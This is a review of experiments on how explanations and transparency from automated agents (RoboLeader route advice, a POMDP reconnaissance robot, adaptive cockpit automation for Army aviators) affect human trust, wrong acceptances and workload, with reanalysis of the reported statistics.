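An operator who only becomes more willing to agree still improves from 83 to 85. In signal-detection terms, this operator's sensitivity stays about the same, and only the threshold for accepting advice changes. The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment come closest to this pattern. With high transparency, they accepted more correct advice and were more biased towards agreeing, but their sensitivity did not improve.

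Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled six of their group's experiments, including the two from 2025. On average, high transparency led people to accept more correct advice and improved sensitivity, but did not change how often they correctly rejected bad advice, which matches the third row. Calibration therefore improved, but only through less disuse. The average may somewhat overstate the benefit. All four earlier experiments in the pool found better sensitivity, so the 2021 experiment in which transparency made sensitivity worse cannot have been one of them.

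Only the IMPACT experiments show the pattern in the last row, and the most likely reason is that their agent was wrong so often. People who know that three recommendations in eight are bad have good reason to read the agent's explanations. Results from Gegoff and colleagues' less reliable Recommender support this. Transparency did not improve correct rejection across their whole experiment, but the 2024 paper from the same laboratory reports that it did among people whose Recommender was right only 65% of the time. The source of the errors could also explain the difference, because IMPACT's participants had information that the agent did not. An experiment that gave operators such information and varied the agent's reliability could distinguish between these two causes. If reliability is the cause, explanations will help people least in catching the rare mistakes of a very reliable agent.

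## When RoboLeader's reasons reduced or increased wrong acceptance

IMPACT's participants may have caught bad plans because the agent was wrong so often, or because they had information it lacked. Both were also true in two experiments with RoboLeader, the program that recommends routes for a team of robots. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the first experiment, people accepted far fewer wrong recommendations when RoboLeader gave a reason, but adding one more detail to the reason reversed most of that improvement. In the second experiment, people had information about both possible routes, and reasons made little difference.

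### The convoy task

Participants took a simulated convoy of their own manned vehicle, a ground robot and a drone through a town. Icons on a map marked possible hazards, such as a roadside bomb, a sniper, a roadblock, fog or an area without radio contact. Six times in each mission, RoboLeader proposed a detour from the planned route, and the participant accepted or rejected it. Each participant completed three missions of about half an hour each and made 18 decisions in total.

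Four of the six detours in each mission were right. The other two were unnecessary, which participants could tell from command's text messages saying whether the activity on the route was real or had cleared. Those messages were easy to miss because some messages were for other units and command also asked 18 questions per mission, such as how many dump trucks the convoy had passed. At the same time, participants watched the vehicles' camera feeds and clicked on any threats they saw.

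When RoboLeader proposed a detour, participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge it, and the simulation then paused until they decided. Participants could therefore overlook or forget a message from command because of their other tasks, but those tasks could not interrupt the decision once the pause began.

### Naming the hazard and dating the report

Each participant saw one of three kinds of message, which *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016) reproduces in full. The shortest was "Change to convoy path recommended", with no reason. A longer version also named the hazard, for example "Activity in area: Potential IED" (an improvised explosive device, or homemade bomb), and advised a detour to avoid it. The longest version added only a time of report, such as "TOR: 1", which meant RoboLeader had received the information an hour earlier.

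The researchers added the time to encourage people to judge the quality of RoboLeader's information. They explained what the number meant but not how to use it, and how much a report's age matters depends on the hazard. Suppose fog has a 50% chance of lifting in any two-hour period. A report of fog has a 71% chance of still being true after one hour, but a 13% chance after six. A bomb stays where it is until somebody removes it or sets it off, so a six-hour-old report of one is still worth heeding.

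In the first experiment, the number was also nearly constant. Fifteen of the 18 messages showed a 1, and the other three showed a 2 or 3. Six recommendations were wrong, so at least three of those came with a 1, and nobody could have told good advice from bad by the number alone.

The number could still have helped participants who compared it with command's messages. A mission lasted half an hour, so any message command sent during it was more recent than a report from an hour ago. Participants who worked this out would have believed command and rejected the detour, but those who took "1" to mean "recent" may have found RoboLeader more convincing.

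### Information about one route

In the first experiment, 60 people from the University of Central Florida and the surrounding area completed the task, 20 with each kind of message. Their average age was 21. The researchers dismissed three others who fell asleep. The map showed hazards on the planned route only. The table gives the average results.

| | No reason | Hazard named | Hazard and time |
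|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Wrong rejections (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Right choices (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Seconds per decision | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 |

When RoboLeader named the hazard, wrong acceptances fell by about two-thirds (p = 0.001), with no significant change in wrong rejections. People were therefore better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, not just more reluctant to agree. When RoboLeader also gave the time, wrong acceptances more than doubled from that lower level (p = 0.016). The researchers had predicted both changes, which makes them less likely to be flukes.

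The evidence on choices overall is weaker. The improvement from naming the hazard narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), and the decline after adding the time was not significant. An earlier paper on the experiment, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), states without qualification that performance decreased when reasoning became more transparent. This claim holds for wrong acceptances but is too strong for choices overall.

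Participants also varied widely, which the averages don't show. When RoboLeader gave no reason, six of the 20 participants accepted every wrong recommendation and only two accepted none. When it named the hazard, nine accepted none. When it also gave the time of report, six accepted none. Those six made no wrong rejections either, and they had half of the perfect scores in the whole experiment. The time of report evidently didn't confuse everyone, but some people who saw it did about as badly as those given no reason.

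Wrong acceptance was less serious than it looks, because the researchers had told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the planned one. Accepting a needless detour put nobody in danger, and Wright and colleagues acknowledge that participants had no strong reason to reject one. Some of the people who accepted half or more of the wrong recommendations may simply have been cautious. That instruction cannot explain the differences between the groups, because all three received it.

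### Less trust, better choices

People who saw only the hazard used RoboLeader best but trusted it least. On a 12-item trust questionnaire that closely follows the Jian scale, they scored significantly lower than people who also saw the time (p = 0.029), and lower, though not significantly, than people who got no reason. They also rated RoboLeader as significantly less usable than the no-reason group did, even though they made a third as many wrong acceptances.

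Participants filled in the questionnaire after all three missions, by which time those who had caught more of RoboLeader's errors had seen more evidence that it was unreliable. Catching the errors may therefore have lowered their trust, rather than low trust helping them catch the errors. Either way, choosing a message by people's ratings would have meant choosing a worse one, as with the IMPACT interface.

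### Information about both routes

The second experiment had 60 new participants, again with an average age of 21. This time the map showed one hazard on the planned route and two on the alternative. RoboLeader's reasons covered all three, with a letter for how much weight it gave each. One message listed "Potential IED (H)", "Gunfire/Sniper (M)" and "Dense Fog (L)", for high, medium and low. The longest version also included how long ago each hazard was reported, in this case one, four and six hours.

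| | No reason | Hazards named | Hazards and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Wrong rejections (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Right choices (of 18) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Seconds per decision | 10.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |

The kind of message had no significant effect on any of these measures. This is only weak evidence that reasons don't matter here, because people without reasons accepted just one wrong recommendation in six, which left little for reasons to prevent. The times of report may again have done some harm that the experiment missed. With groups of 20 and scores this varied, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.2 wrong acceptances or more, twice the difference in the table. Results also varied with people's complacency potential, spatial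 ability and working memory.

People who got no reasons seemed to overtrust RoboLeader less when they had information about both routes. Wrong acceptances fell from 3.25 in one experiment to 1.00 in the other, but wrong rejections rose from 0.85 to 3.75, and people made slightly fewer right choices overall.

Sensitivity (d′), here the ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, helps separate the two changes. The values below are approximate because they come from group averages.

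| d′ | No reason | Hazards named | Hazards and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about one route | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Information about both routes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

When RoboLeader gave no reasons, people were about equally good at spotting errors in both experiments. The extra information about a second route mostly made them less willing to accept any detour, right or wrong. When RoboLeader named the hazards, people with information about both routes were clearly worse at spotting errors than people with information about only one.

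Wright and colleagues suspect that the design encouraged rejection. With one hazard on the planned route and two on the alternative, participants had more reasons to reject the detour than to accept it. The researchers therefore warn against treating the comparison as showing the effect of more information in general.

The weights may have added to the problem, because RoboLeader did not explain them. In two messages, it gave fog a high weight and gunfire a medium one, and recommended a detour that avoided the fog but apparently led past the gunfire. A participant who would rather drive through fog than past gunfire had a sensible reason to refuse. If the researchers had scored the detour as correct, that refusal counted as an error.

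### Complacency or overload

Two common explanations for wrong acceptance are complacency and overload. A complacent operator leaves the decision to the machine without properly checking it, usually because they have other work to do. An overloaded operator tries to check but cannot make sense of all the information. Designers need to know which problem they are addressing, because a complacent operator may need a reason to engage with the decision, while an overloaded one may need less to read. Wright and colleagues' main measure cannot separate the two, because it counts every wrong acceptance as complacent behaviour.

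In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) analysed where people looked on the screen when they had information about only one route. They conclude from this and from people's choices that the two groups with many wrong acceptances made them for different reasons. Participants who got no reason were probably complacent, while those who saw the time of report were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information.

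The first half of this is plausible, but other measurements from the same experiment fit poorly with the second. People who saw the time reported the lowest average workload, though the difference was not significant. They also rated time pressure and frustration lower than people who saw only the hazard did, but these differences did not meet the stricter threshold the researchers set for testing six ratings separately. They found as many targets as the other groups and answered questions about their surroundings better than people who saw only the hazard (p = 0.019). Overload should have made them do worse on at least one of these tasks. Their results look more like those of people who left the route to RoboLeader and concentrated on the cameras, a trade-off that Wright and colleagues suggest in their longer report.

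Pupil size and the number and length of fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) did not differ significantly between groups either. But these measures were averaged over whole missions, and only 12 people per group had complete data. The eighteen decisions took about eight seconds each, less than two and a half minutes in total out of an hour and a half, so a brief struggle at each one would barely change the averages. Analysing gaze by screen area suits the question better because it can separate looks at the route information from looks at the cameras.

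Decision times do not establish whether complacency caused the wrong acceptances. If complacent people agree without thinking, they should accept wrong recommendations quickly. Yet people who saw no reasons took an average of 8.0 seconds to accept a wrong recommendation and 7.5 seconds to reject one. People who saw the time of report took 7.9 and 8.1 seconds. People who saw only the hazard accepted wrong recommendations fastest, in 6.1 seconds, but did so least often.

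In the first experiment, the amount of text is unlikely to have overloaded people. The longest message had only one label and one digit more than the version that worked best, and the simulation was paused while people considered it. If the time of report overwhelmed anyone, it was probably because they did not know how to use it. Someone puzzled by the number may assume that RoboLeader has already taken it into account and accept the recommendation. That person would have first tried to check the advice and then deferred to it, so the two explanations may describe different stages of the same decision.

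The second experiment provides somewhat better evidence of overload. Its longest messages listed three hazards, three weights and three times, and people who saw them found 40 targets on average, compared with 48 for people who saw the hazards and weights without times (p = 0.052). But people who got reasons of either kind had smaller pupils than people who got none (p = 0.045), which usually indicates a lower workload.

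### Reasons that expose an error

When RoboLeader named the hazard, it gave participants no new facts, because the map icon already showed the hazard and command had already reported whether it was still there. The message probably worked as a reminder. Reading that the detour is meant to avoid a roadblock prompts a participant to recall that command has just declared the road clear. When RoboLeader gives no reason, the participant has to look up the hazard and connect it to command's report unaided.

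The note about fog in IMPACT and the storm symbol in the Australian vehicle task both showed people something specific that the agent had assumed or taken into account, which they could compare with information from elsewhere. The time of report was also specific, but participants had no rule for using it. It might have helped if both sources had dated their reports, so that a participant could see that RoboLeader's report of a bomb was an hour old and command's all-clear ten minutes old. The researchers did not test such a display, or training in how to use the number. Their result is therefore good evidence against adding details that operators don't know how to use, but not against telling them how old a report is.

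A reason of this kind can expose an error only if the operator has other evidence about the same thing. In the convoy task, command always supplied that evidence. If RoboLeader had suggested a needless detour because of a false bomb report that nobody had contradicted, mentioning the bomb would probably have made operators more likely to accept the detour.

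## A reconnaissance robot that explains its findings

People in the convoy task could catch RoboLeader's mistakes because command sent them messages about what was really on the route. A soldier about to follow a robot into an unfamiliar building may have no such messages. Ning Wang and David Pynadath of the University of Southern California and Susan Hill of the Army Research Laboratory studied this situation in a series of Army-funded experiments. People could judge the robot's advice only from its own explanations and what they had learned in earlier buildings.

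In these experiments, a person and a simulated robot search a town together. The robot scans each building first, using a camera that can detect gunmen, a microphone that picks up conversations, and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It then declares the building safe or dangerous, and the person decides whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear always works but takes time to put on and take off. Anyone who meets a threat without it dies in the simulation and loses far more time.

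### From sensor readings to a sentence

In *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2015) describe the robot's reasoning as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model for acting on incomplete information. The robot cannot tell directly whether a building is dangerous, so it keeps a probability for each possibility and updates it after each sensor reading, allowing for how often that sensor is wrong. It then works out the likely results of declaring the building safe or dangerous, and chooses the declaration with the higher expected value. The value of a result depends on completing the search, keeping the teammate healthy and saving time.

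*Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams* (Pynadath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a later experiment in which the robot declared a building safe with 63% confidence although there were gunmen inside. The probabilities in this example are illustrative and reproduce the 63% figure.

Suppose one building in five holds gunmen. The robot assumes that its camera misses gunmen 30% of the time and never reports any who are not there. It also assumes that its microphone picks up suspicious talk in 80% of buildings with gunmen and 10% of buildings without. In this building, the camera detects no gunmen but the microphone picks up suspicious talk. The table shows how many buildings out of 1,000 would produce these readings.

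| | With gunmen | Without gunmen |
|---|---|---|
| All buildings | 200 | 800 |
| Camera sees nobody | 60 | 800 |
| Microphone also picks up suspicious talk | 48 | 80 |

Of the 128 buildings that fit both readings, 80 are safe, so the robot is about 63% confident that this one is. But the camera was broken and could not detect gunmen. If the robot were programmed to account for this, it would use only the microphone reading. Suspicious talk occurs in 160 buildings with gunmen and 80 without, so the building would be twice as likely to be dangerous as safe.

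"Safe" was poor advice even when the robot was 63% confident. In that experiment, putting on the gear and taking it off again took 40 seconds, while meeting a threat without it added three minutes. Going in unprotected would therefore add an average of 0.37 × 180, or 67 seconds. The robot presumably gave danger less weight, relative to time, than the experiment's time penalties did. Under those penalties, wearing the gear saves time on average whenever the robot is less than 78% confident that a building is safe. People can apply this rule themselves only if the robot states its confidence.

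The robot produces its explanations from templates, each tied to one part of the model. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) sets out six kinds. Adapted to this building, they would read roughly as follows.

| Part of the model | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Chosen action | I think the building is safe. |
| Belief | I am 63% confident about this assessment. |
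| Likely outcome | Without protective gear, you have a 37% chance of injury. |
| Sensor readings | My camera has detected no gunmen. My microphone picked up a suspicious conversation. |
| Sensor accuracy | My camera misses armed gunmen 30% of the time. |
| Values | The protective gear will slow you down a little. |

### Testing the explanations online

For the main online experiment in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. They analysed results from 140 of them, only one of whom was on active military service. Each person completed three missions, each covering eight buildings, with one of six robots. Three of the robots were always right. The other three had a broken camera and sometimes declared a building safe when it held gunmen, so about one in six of their reports was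 wrong. In each set of three, one robot gave no explanation, one stated its confidence and one gave the readings of all three sensors.

The companion paper on the POMDP explanations reports the same or nearly the same averages for these groups and adds a group that saw readings from only the camera and the weapons sensor. The table shows the results for the faulty robot.

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
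|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Advice followed | 74% | 77% | 82% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
| Missions completed successfully | 52% | 43% | 94% | 97% |
| Correct advice accepted (estimate) | 78% | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| Wrong advice rejected (estimate) | 43% | 41% | 67% | 72% |

The last two rows are estimates from the group averages, using

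share of wrong advice rejected = ½ + (share correct − share followed) ÷ (2 × share of advice that is wrong).

This works because following wrong advice adds to the share followed but not to the share correct.

Anyone who followed every report would be right about 83% of the time. People who saw no explanation or only two sensor readings did worse, while people who saw three readings or a confidence level did better. The estimates suggest that the last two explanations reduced both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, as the fuller displays did in Mercado and colleagues' IMPACT experiment.

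The two-sensor explanation failed because it was the same whether the robot was right or wrong. In a building with gunmen, the broken camera detected nobody and the weapons sensor found no weapons, just as in a safe building. Only the microphone gave a different reading. The three-sensor explanation included that reading, which lowered the confidence level.

The same test applies to explanations written by language models. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that condenses an agent's decision rule into a decision tree, a branching series of simple checks. The method then extracts the path that applies to the current situation, and a language model turns it into a written explanation. The wording can vary more than a template's, but here it would help someone catch the robot's mistake only if it mentioned the microphone or the robot's uncertainty.

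Explanations made no significant difference with the perfect robot. People still ignored 7% to 12% of its advice, so explanations did not eliminate disuse.

The improvement in completed missions is less certain than the improvement in decisions. According to the companion paper, the researchers first tested the robots that gave no explanation and those that gave two sensor readings, and added the other two kinds later. Even with the perfect robot, people in the first round completed about three-quarters of their missions, compared with more than nine in ten in the second round. The second group may have been better at the task. But they made no more correct decisions with the perfect robot than the first group did, so greater skill is a harder explanation to support for the difference in decisions with the faulty one.

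The researchers excluded some people for incomplete records. All of them had received an explanation, and those who gave up might have done badly. But even if a quarter of the confidence group had dropped out and would have done no better than people without explanations, the group would still have averaged about 87% correct decisions.

### Why trust rose in a faulty robot

With the two useful explanations, people trusted the faulty robot almost as much as the perfect one. They were also better at rejecting its wrong advice, which suggests they weren't overtrusting it. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the robot more because its explanations made it more useful. They contrast this with the explanation in Dzindolet's experiments, which excused the detector's mistakes but did little to help students spot them.

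*The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017) looked more closely at 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot. Trust was highest among those who ignored a wrong report and then followed the next correct one. In the third mission, trust correlated fairly strongly with the share of correct decisions (r = 0.54) but only weakly with the share of advice followed (r = 0.28). A robot that estimated trust by counting how often its teammate followed its advice would therefore often be wrong.

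People may think better of a robot because they did well themselves. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), Gurney, Pynadath and Wang compared people who had received the same advice but made different choices. In data from the online experiments, the more often people chose correctly, the higher they rated the robot's benevolence and integrity. Some of the extra trust in robots that gave useful explanations may therefore reflect people's own success.

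In the first RoboLeader experiment, the group that caught the most errors trusted the program least. Those participants learned of the errors from command's messages, but the reconnaissance robot's own explanations revealed its errors, so people may have given it some of the credit for catching them.

### Cadets and stated confidence

In *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) repeated the task with cadets at West Point. The 61 who completed all eight missions had an average age of 19. Each mission had 15 buildings, a ten-minute limit and a new robot. Every robot had a broken camera and wrongly declared three of the buildings safe. Half of the robots stated their confidence and half gave no explanation. All the differences in the table are significant.

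| | No explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Feeling of understanding its decisions (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for identifying the faulty parts (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Advice followed | 89% | 79% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85% |

Wang and colleagues point out that cadets who saw confidence levels followed 79% of the advice, close to the 80% that was right. As the example of Soldiers A and B shows, that match alone is weak evidence of calibration. The share of correct decisions is stronger evidence. Following every report would have made 80% of decisions correct, and cadets did better than that with confidence levels and worse without them. By the same formula as before, they rejected about two-thirds of the wrong reports when the robot stated its confidence and almost none when it did not.

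The robot's stated confidence was unusually informative in this task. In the mission that Pynadath and colleagues describe building by building, the robot was 63% confident in each of its three wrong reports and at least 86% confident in the other 12. A cadet who ignored every report below 80% would have made no mistakes. Cadets made every decision correctly in 108 of the roughly 250 missions where the robot gave confidence levels, but in none of the missions where it didn't. They also improved with practice, from nine flawless missions in the first town to 19 in the seventh. A robot in the field would sometimes be confident and wrong, and stating its confidence would then make matters worse.

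Some cadets misused the number, apparently ignoring any report below 90% confidence. One such report identified a building as dangerous with 86% confidence, and they entered it without gear and met a chemical, biological or nuclear threat. Low confidence in a "safe" report is a reason to wear the gear, but after a "dangerous" report the gear is still worth the 40-second delay unless the chance of danger is below 22%. Operators would therefore need to learn what the number means for each kind of report instead of using a single cut-off for trusting the robot.

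Confidence levels also made cadets worse at working out what was wrong with the robot, even though they felt they understood it better. Wang and colleagues suggest that cadets without explanations had to learn from the robot's mistakes and so thought harder about what caused them. A soldier who knows that the camera is broken can have it repaired, or rely on the robot to detect chemical threats but not gunmen. The cadets might have learned this from sensor readings, but the experiment did not include any.

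### Appearance and admitting mistakes

Half of the robots in the cadet experiment looked like dogs and half like ordinary wheeled robots. After the first mission, cadets trusted the doglike robots less than the wheeled ones (3.58 compared with 4.39, p = 0.014). The researchers had expected cadets to trust the doglike robots more, as they might trust a real dog. The difference was not significant from the second mission onwards, and appearance did not significantly affect cadets' decisions.

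Half of the robots also admitted each mistake and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. These admissions and promises had no significant overall effect on trust or decisions. Among robots that gave no explanation, those that admitted mistakes were trusted slightly more (3.13 compared with 2.86), but the evidence that admissions mattered more for these robots than for those that gave explanations was borderline (p = 0.054). Cadets had a new robot for every mission, so they never saw one keep its promise.

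A later online experiment used a robot that did learn during the mission. Gurney and colleagues report that people followed its advice more, and made more correct decisions, when it explained both its decisions and what it had learned from the results than when it explained only its decisions or gave no explanation. In one message about its learning, the robot admitted a mistake and said it had updated its model, but added that the same readings would still lead to the same recommendation.

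*Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reports that this robot made only five mistakes in 45 buildings. People could therefore make more correct decisions just by following more of its advice. Compliance rose mainly when the robot advised leaving the gear off, which was usually right but could be deadly when wrong. The result is good evidence that explaining what the robot has learned reduces disuse, but not that it helps people recognise the robot's next mistake.

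## Army aviators and automation that takes over tasks

Adaptive automation goes further than the reconnaissance robot, which gave advice and left the decision to its teammate. It takes over part of a person's work when it estimates that the person has too much to do, and hands the work back when they have too little. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (November 2025), by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, reports an experiment on how these handovers should happen. The participants were 24 rated (qualified) Army aviators, whereas most of the transparency experiments described so far used students.

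### Who decides when automation starts

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, an earlier review from the same laboratory (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes adaptive automation from two older kinds. Static automation, such as an ordinary autopilot, does a fixed job until the pilot intervenes. With adaptable automation, the pilot chooses how much to hand over. With adaptive automation, the system sets that amount automatically, based on the pilot's physiology or performance, or on the phase of flight. Among 2,555 search results, the reviewers found only 13 studies that had used adaptive automation in aviation.

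Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, described the main trade-off in who decides when automation takes over. People may find the system unpredictable if it decides, but making each decision themselves adds to their work. They recommended that early systems either ask permission or announce that they will take over unless the person objects, and act without permission only for safety or to protect the crew.

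The Army had already sponsored experiments on automation that adapted to a person's performance. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) had 16 young adults supervise a drone and a ground robot in five-minute simulated missions while answering radio messages and watching a map for icons that moved. Halfway through each mission, software always started identifying the drone's targets in one condition and never did in another. In the adaptive condition, it started only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far. In the second half of the mission, people noticed 23% of the changes without the software, 43% when it always started and 58% in the adaptive condition, where they also reported the least workload. But the software started in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, so people received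 almost the same help as when it always started, and it is unclear why they did so much better. The experiment did not measure trust.

### Four tasks and a workload model

The aviators in the 2025 experiment had flown for an average of 2,590 hours. They used a desktop simulation that Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, describe in detail. It has four tasks, which the aviators did all at once:

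- using a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target;
- pressing the right button within five seconds when one of four lights came on;
- retuning a radio when they heard their own call sign, and ignoring messages for others;
- switching pumps on and off to keep two draining fuel tanks near a set level.

Automation could take over any of these tasks. The researchers set it to score 85 out of 100 on the joystick task and about 80 on the others, which is similar to or slightly better than a novice's performance.

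A real adaptive system would have to detect overload, perhaps from heart rate or pupil size. These signals are noisy, and *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (2017), which tested a robot that offered help based on such measures, notes that they vary widely between people. Vogl and colleagues avoided the problem by using a computer model to calculate workload scores in advance for 192 combinations of task demands. During the scenario, the program looked up the score for the current combination. It also had the scenario's script, so it could project workload five seconds ahead. When the score passed an upper limit, the program picked the task whose removal would help most, and when the score fell below a lower limit, it picked a task to give back. The program therefore responded to the scenario's demands, whether or not the aviator was coping with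 them.

Each aviator completed four ten-minute trials, one for each combination of two factors. The first factor was whether handoffs between the aviator and the program were voluntary or forced. In voluntary trials, a task's switch turned red to suggest handing the task over or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided whether to do so. In forced trials, the program made the change and the aviator could not reverse it.

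The second factor was the display. The opaque display showed aviators only the switches. The transparent display added a panel with a graph of their estimated workload, the limits that triggered a handover, and controls for changing how the program made its decisions.

### Content, clutter and controls

The panel showed when and why the program would act, which in Lee and See's terms is information about process, not performance. It did not show whether the automation would do a task better than the aviator, which is what an aviator most needs to know when deciding whether to accept an offer. It also did not help with the four tasks, and aviators had to look away from them to read it. In the IMPACT experiments, fuller displays did not increase students' workload, but the added information there was about the choice the students had to make.

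The explanation was even less useful in forced trials, because the aviators could not refuse a handover. They could still use the panel's controls and may have adjusted the settings so that the automation started sooner, which complicates the comparison between displays. Automation was in use 14% of the time in forced trials with the panel and 6% without it, but the difference was not significant.

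The transparent display added information, clutter and control at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A panel of the same size filled with irrelevant information would have tested the effect of clutter, and a panel without controls would have shown whether the controls mattered.

### The reported workload cost

Vogl and colleagues predicted that the transparent display would reduce workload. When they analysed ten measures together, they found a significant difference between the displays (p = 0.002) and concluded that the transparent one had increased workload. The type of handoff had no significant overall effect on workload (p = 0.205). The table gives the averages for some of the main measures. Higher scores are better in all the performance and awareness rows.

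| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights (0 to 100) | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio (0 to 100) | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Fuel (0 to 100) | 77.5 | 82.7 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Perceiving the situation (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
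| Understanding it (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Foreseeing what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Trust in the automation's performance (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Looking at the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

These averages do not support the conclusion about workload. Aviators' NASA-TLX ratings were almost the same with both displays (p = 0.765), and so were the ratings they gave every 30 seconds during the trials (p = 0.563). Of the ten measures, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly between displays. Vogl and colleagues write that the transparent display made both worse, but in their table of averages both were better with it.

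The conflict may come from a mix-up over signs. Before the analysis, Vogl and colleagues reversed the performance scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload, which turned an efficiency of 0.83 into −0.83. The opaque display then had the higher reversed scores, which should count as more workload, but they interpret them as greater efficiency. Alternatively, the table may be wrong and the text right. Either way, the p value of 0.002 is evidence that the displays made a difference, but it does not establish that transparency increased workload. The experiment therefore adds little support for the idea that overload explains the wrong acceptances in the RoboLeader study.

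### What aviators knew about the situation

At intervals, the simulation froze, the screen went white and the aviators answered questions about what was happening. They understood the situation better with voluntary handoffs, scoring an average of 0.84 compared with 0.64 for forced ones (p < 0.001). Part of this advantage may be because one question asked which tasks had recently been automated, which would be easier to remember for aviators who had made the handoffs themselves.

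When handoffs were voluntary, aviators were slightly worse at perceiving the current state of the tasks (0.56 compared with 0.64, p = 0.020), perhaps because considering each offer took some of their attention. The researchers don't mention this drawback in their recommendations.

With the transparent panel, aviators understood the situation slightly less well than with the opaque one (0.70 compared with 0.78, p = 0.006) but were much better at foreseeing what would come next (0.63 compared with 0.29, p < 0.001). Vogl and colleagues mostly describe foresight as better with the opaque display, which again contradicts their averages, although they conclude that transparency supports foresight. Better foresight with the transparent panel would fit the squad-robot results for displays with predictions.

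### Voluntary handoffs and trust

Vogl and colleagues measured trust using a questionnaire, how much the automation was in use, and how long aviators looked at tasks the automation was doing. They treated less looking as a sign of more trust, and adjusted for each aviator's general tendency to trust automation. When they analysed the measures together, the type of handoff had a significant effect (p = 0.002) and transparency did not (p = 0.098). They concluded that voluntary handoffs improved trust and reduced needless monitoring.

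Only one of the separate measures differed significantly between voluntary and forced handoffs. While the fuel task was automated, aviators spent 13% of their looking time on it in voluntary trials and 26% in forced ones (p = 0.049). Their questionnaire answers barely differed between the two. Trust questionnaires also did not predict behaviour in the laboratory's earlier experiment with 17 aviators.

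Aviators may have had good reason to look at the fuel tanks more during forced takeovers. They could do nothing about the tanks during the takeover, but would have to deal with whatever levels the automation left when the task came back, at a moment they did not choose, so checking was a sensible way to prepare. They had less reason to look in voluntary trials, because they could hand over the pumps when the levels were steady and take them back when convenient. The researchers also describe trust under voluntary handoffs as better calibrated, but they could not test whether trust followed the automation's reliability, because that reliability never changed.

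There is also some evidence of disuse. In voluntary trials, the aviators used the automation only 9% to 15% of the time. Yet their average scores for the lights and the radio were below the automation's set level of 80, and their joystick scores of about 80 were below its 85. They would probably have scored higher if they had handed over these three tasks more often. Letting pilots decide also lets them turn down help that would have improved their results, much as Dzindolet's students chose their own answers over a better detector's.

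Forced handoffs did not solve this problem. Aviators scored an average of 44 on the radio task with forced handoffs and 69 with voluntary ones (p < 0.001), the clearest performance advantage for voluntary handoffs in the experiment. This may be because aviators could choose a good moment to pass on a radio call, while a forced handoff might interrupt them halfway through entering a frequency.

### Advice for cockpit designers

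Vogl and colleagues judged the opaque display with voluntary handoffs best overall and the transparent display with forced handoffs worst. They recommend that:

- pilots start or confirm each handover;
- forced takeovers be kept for emergencies such as avoiding a collision, with a clear reason and a quick way to regain control;
- cockpits use opaque displays by default during demanding phases of flight;
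- transparent displays be available in training, in quieter phases or when a pilot asks for them.

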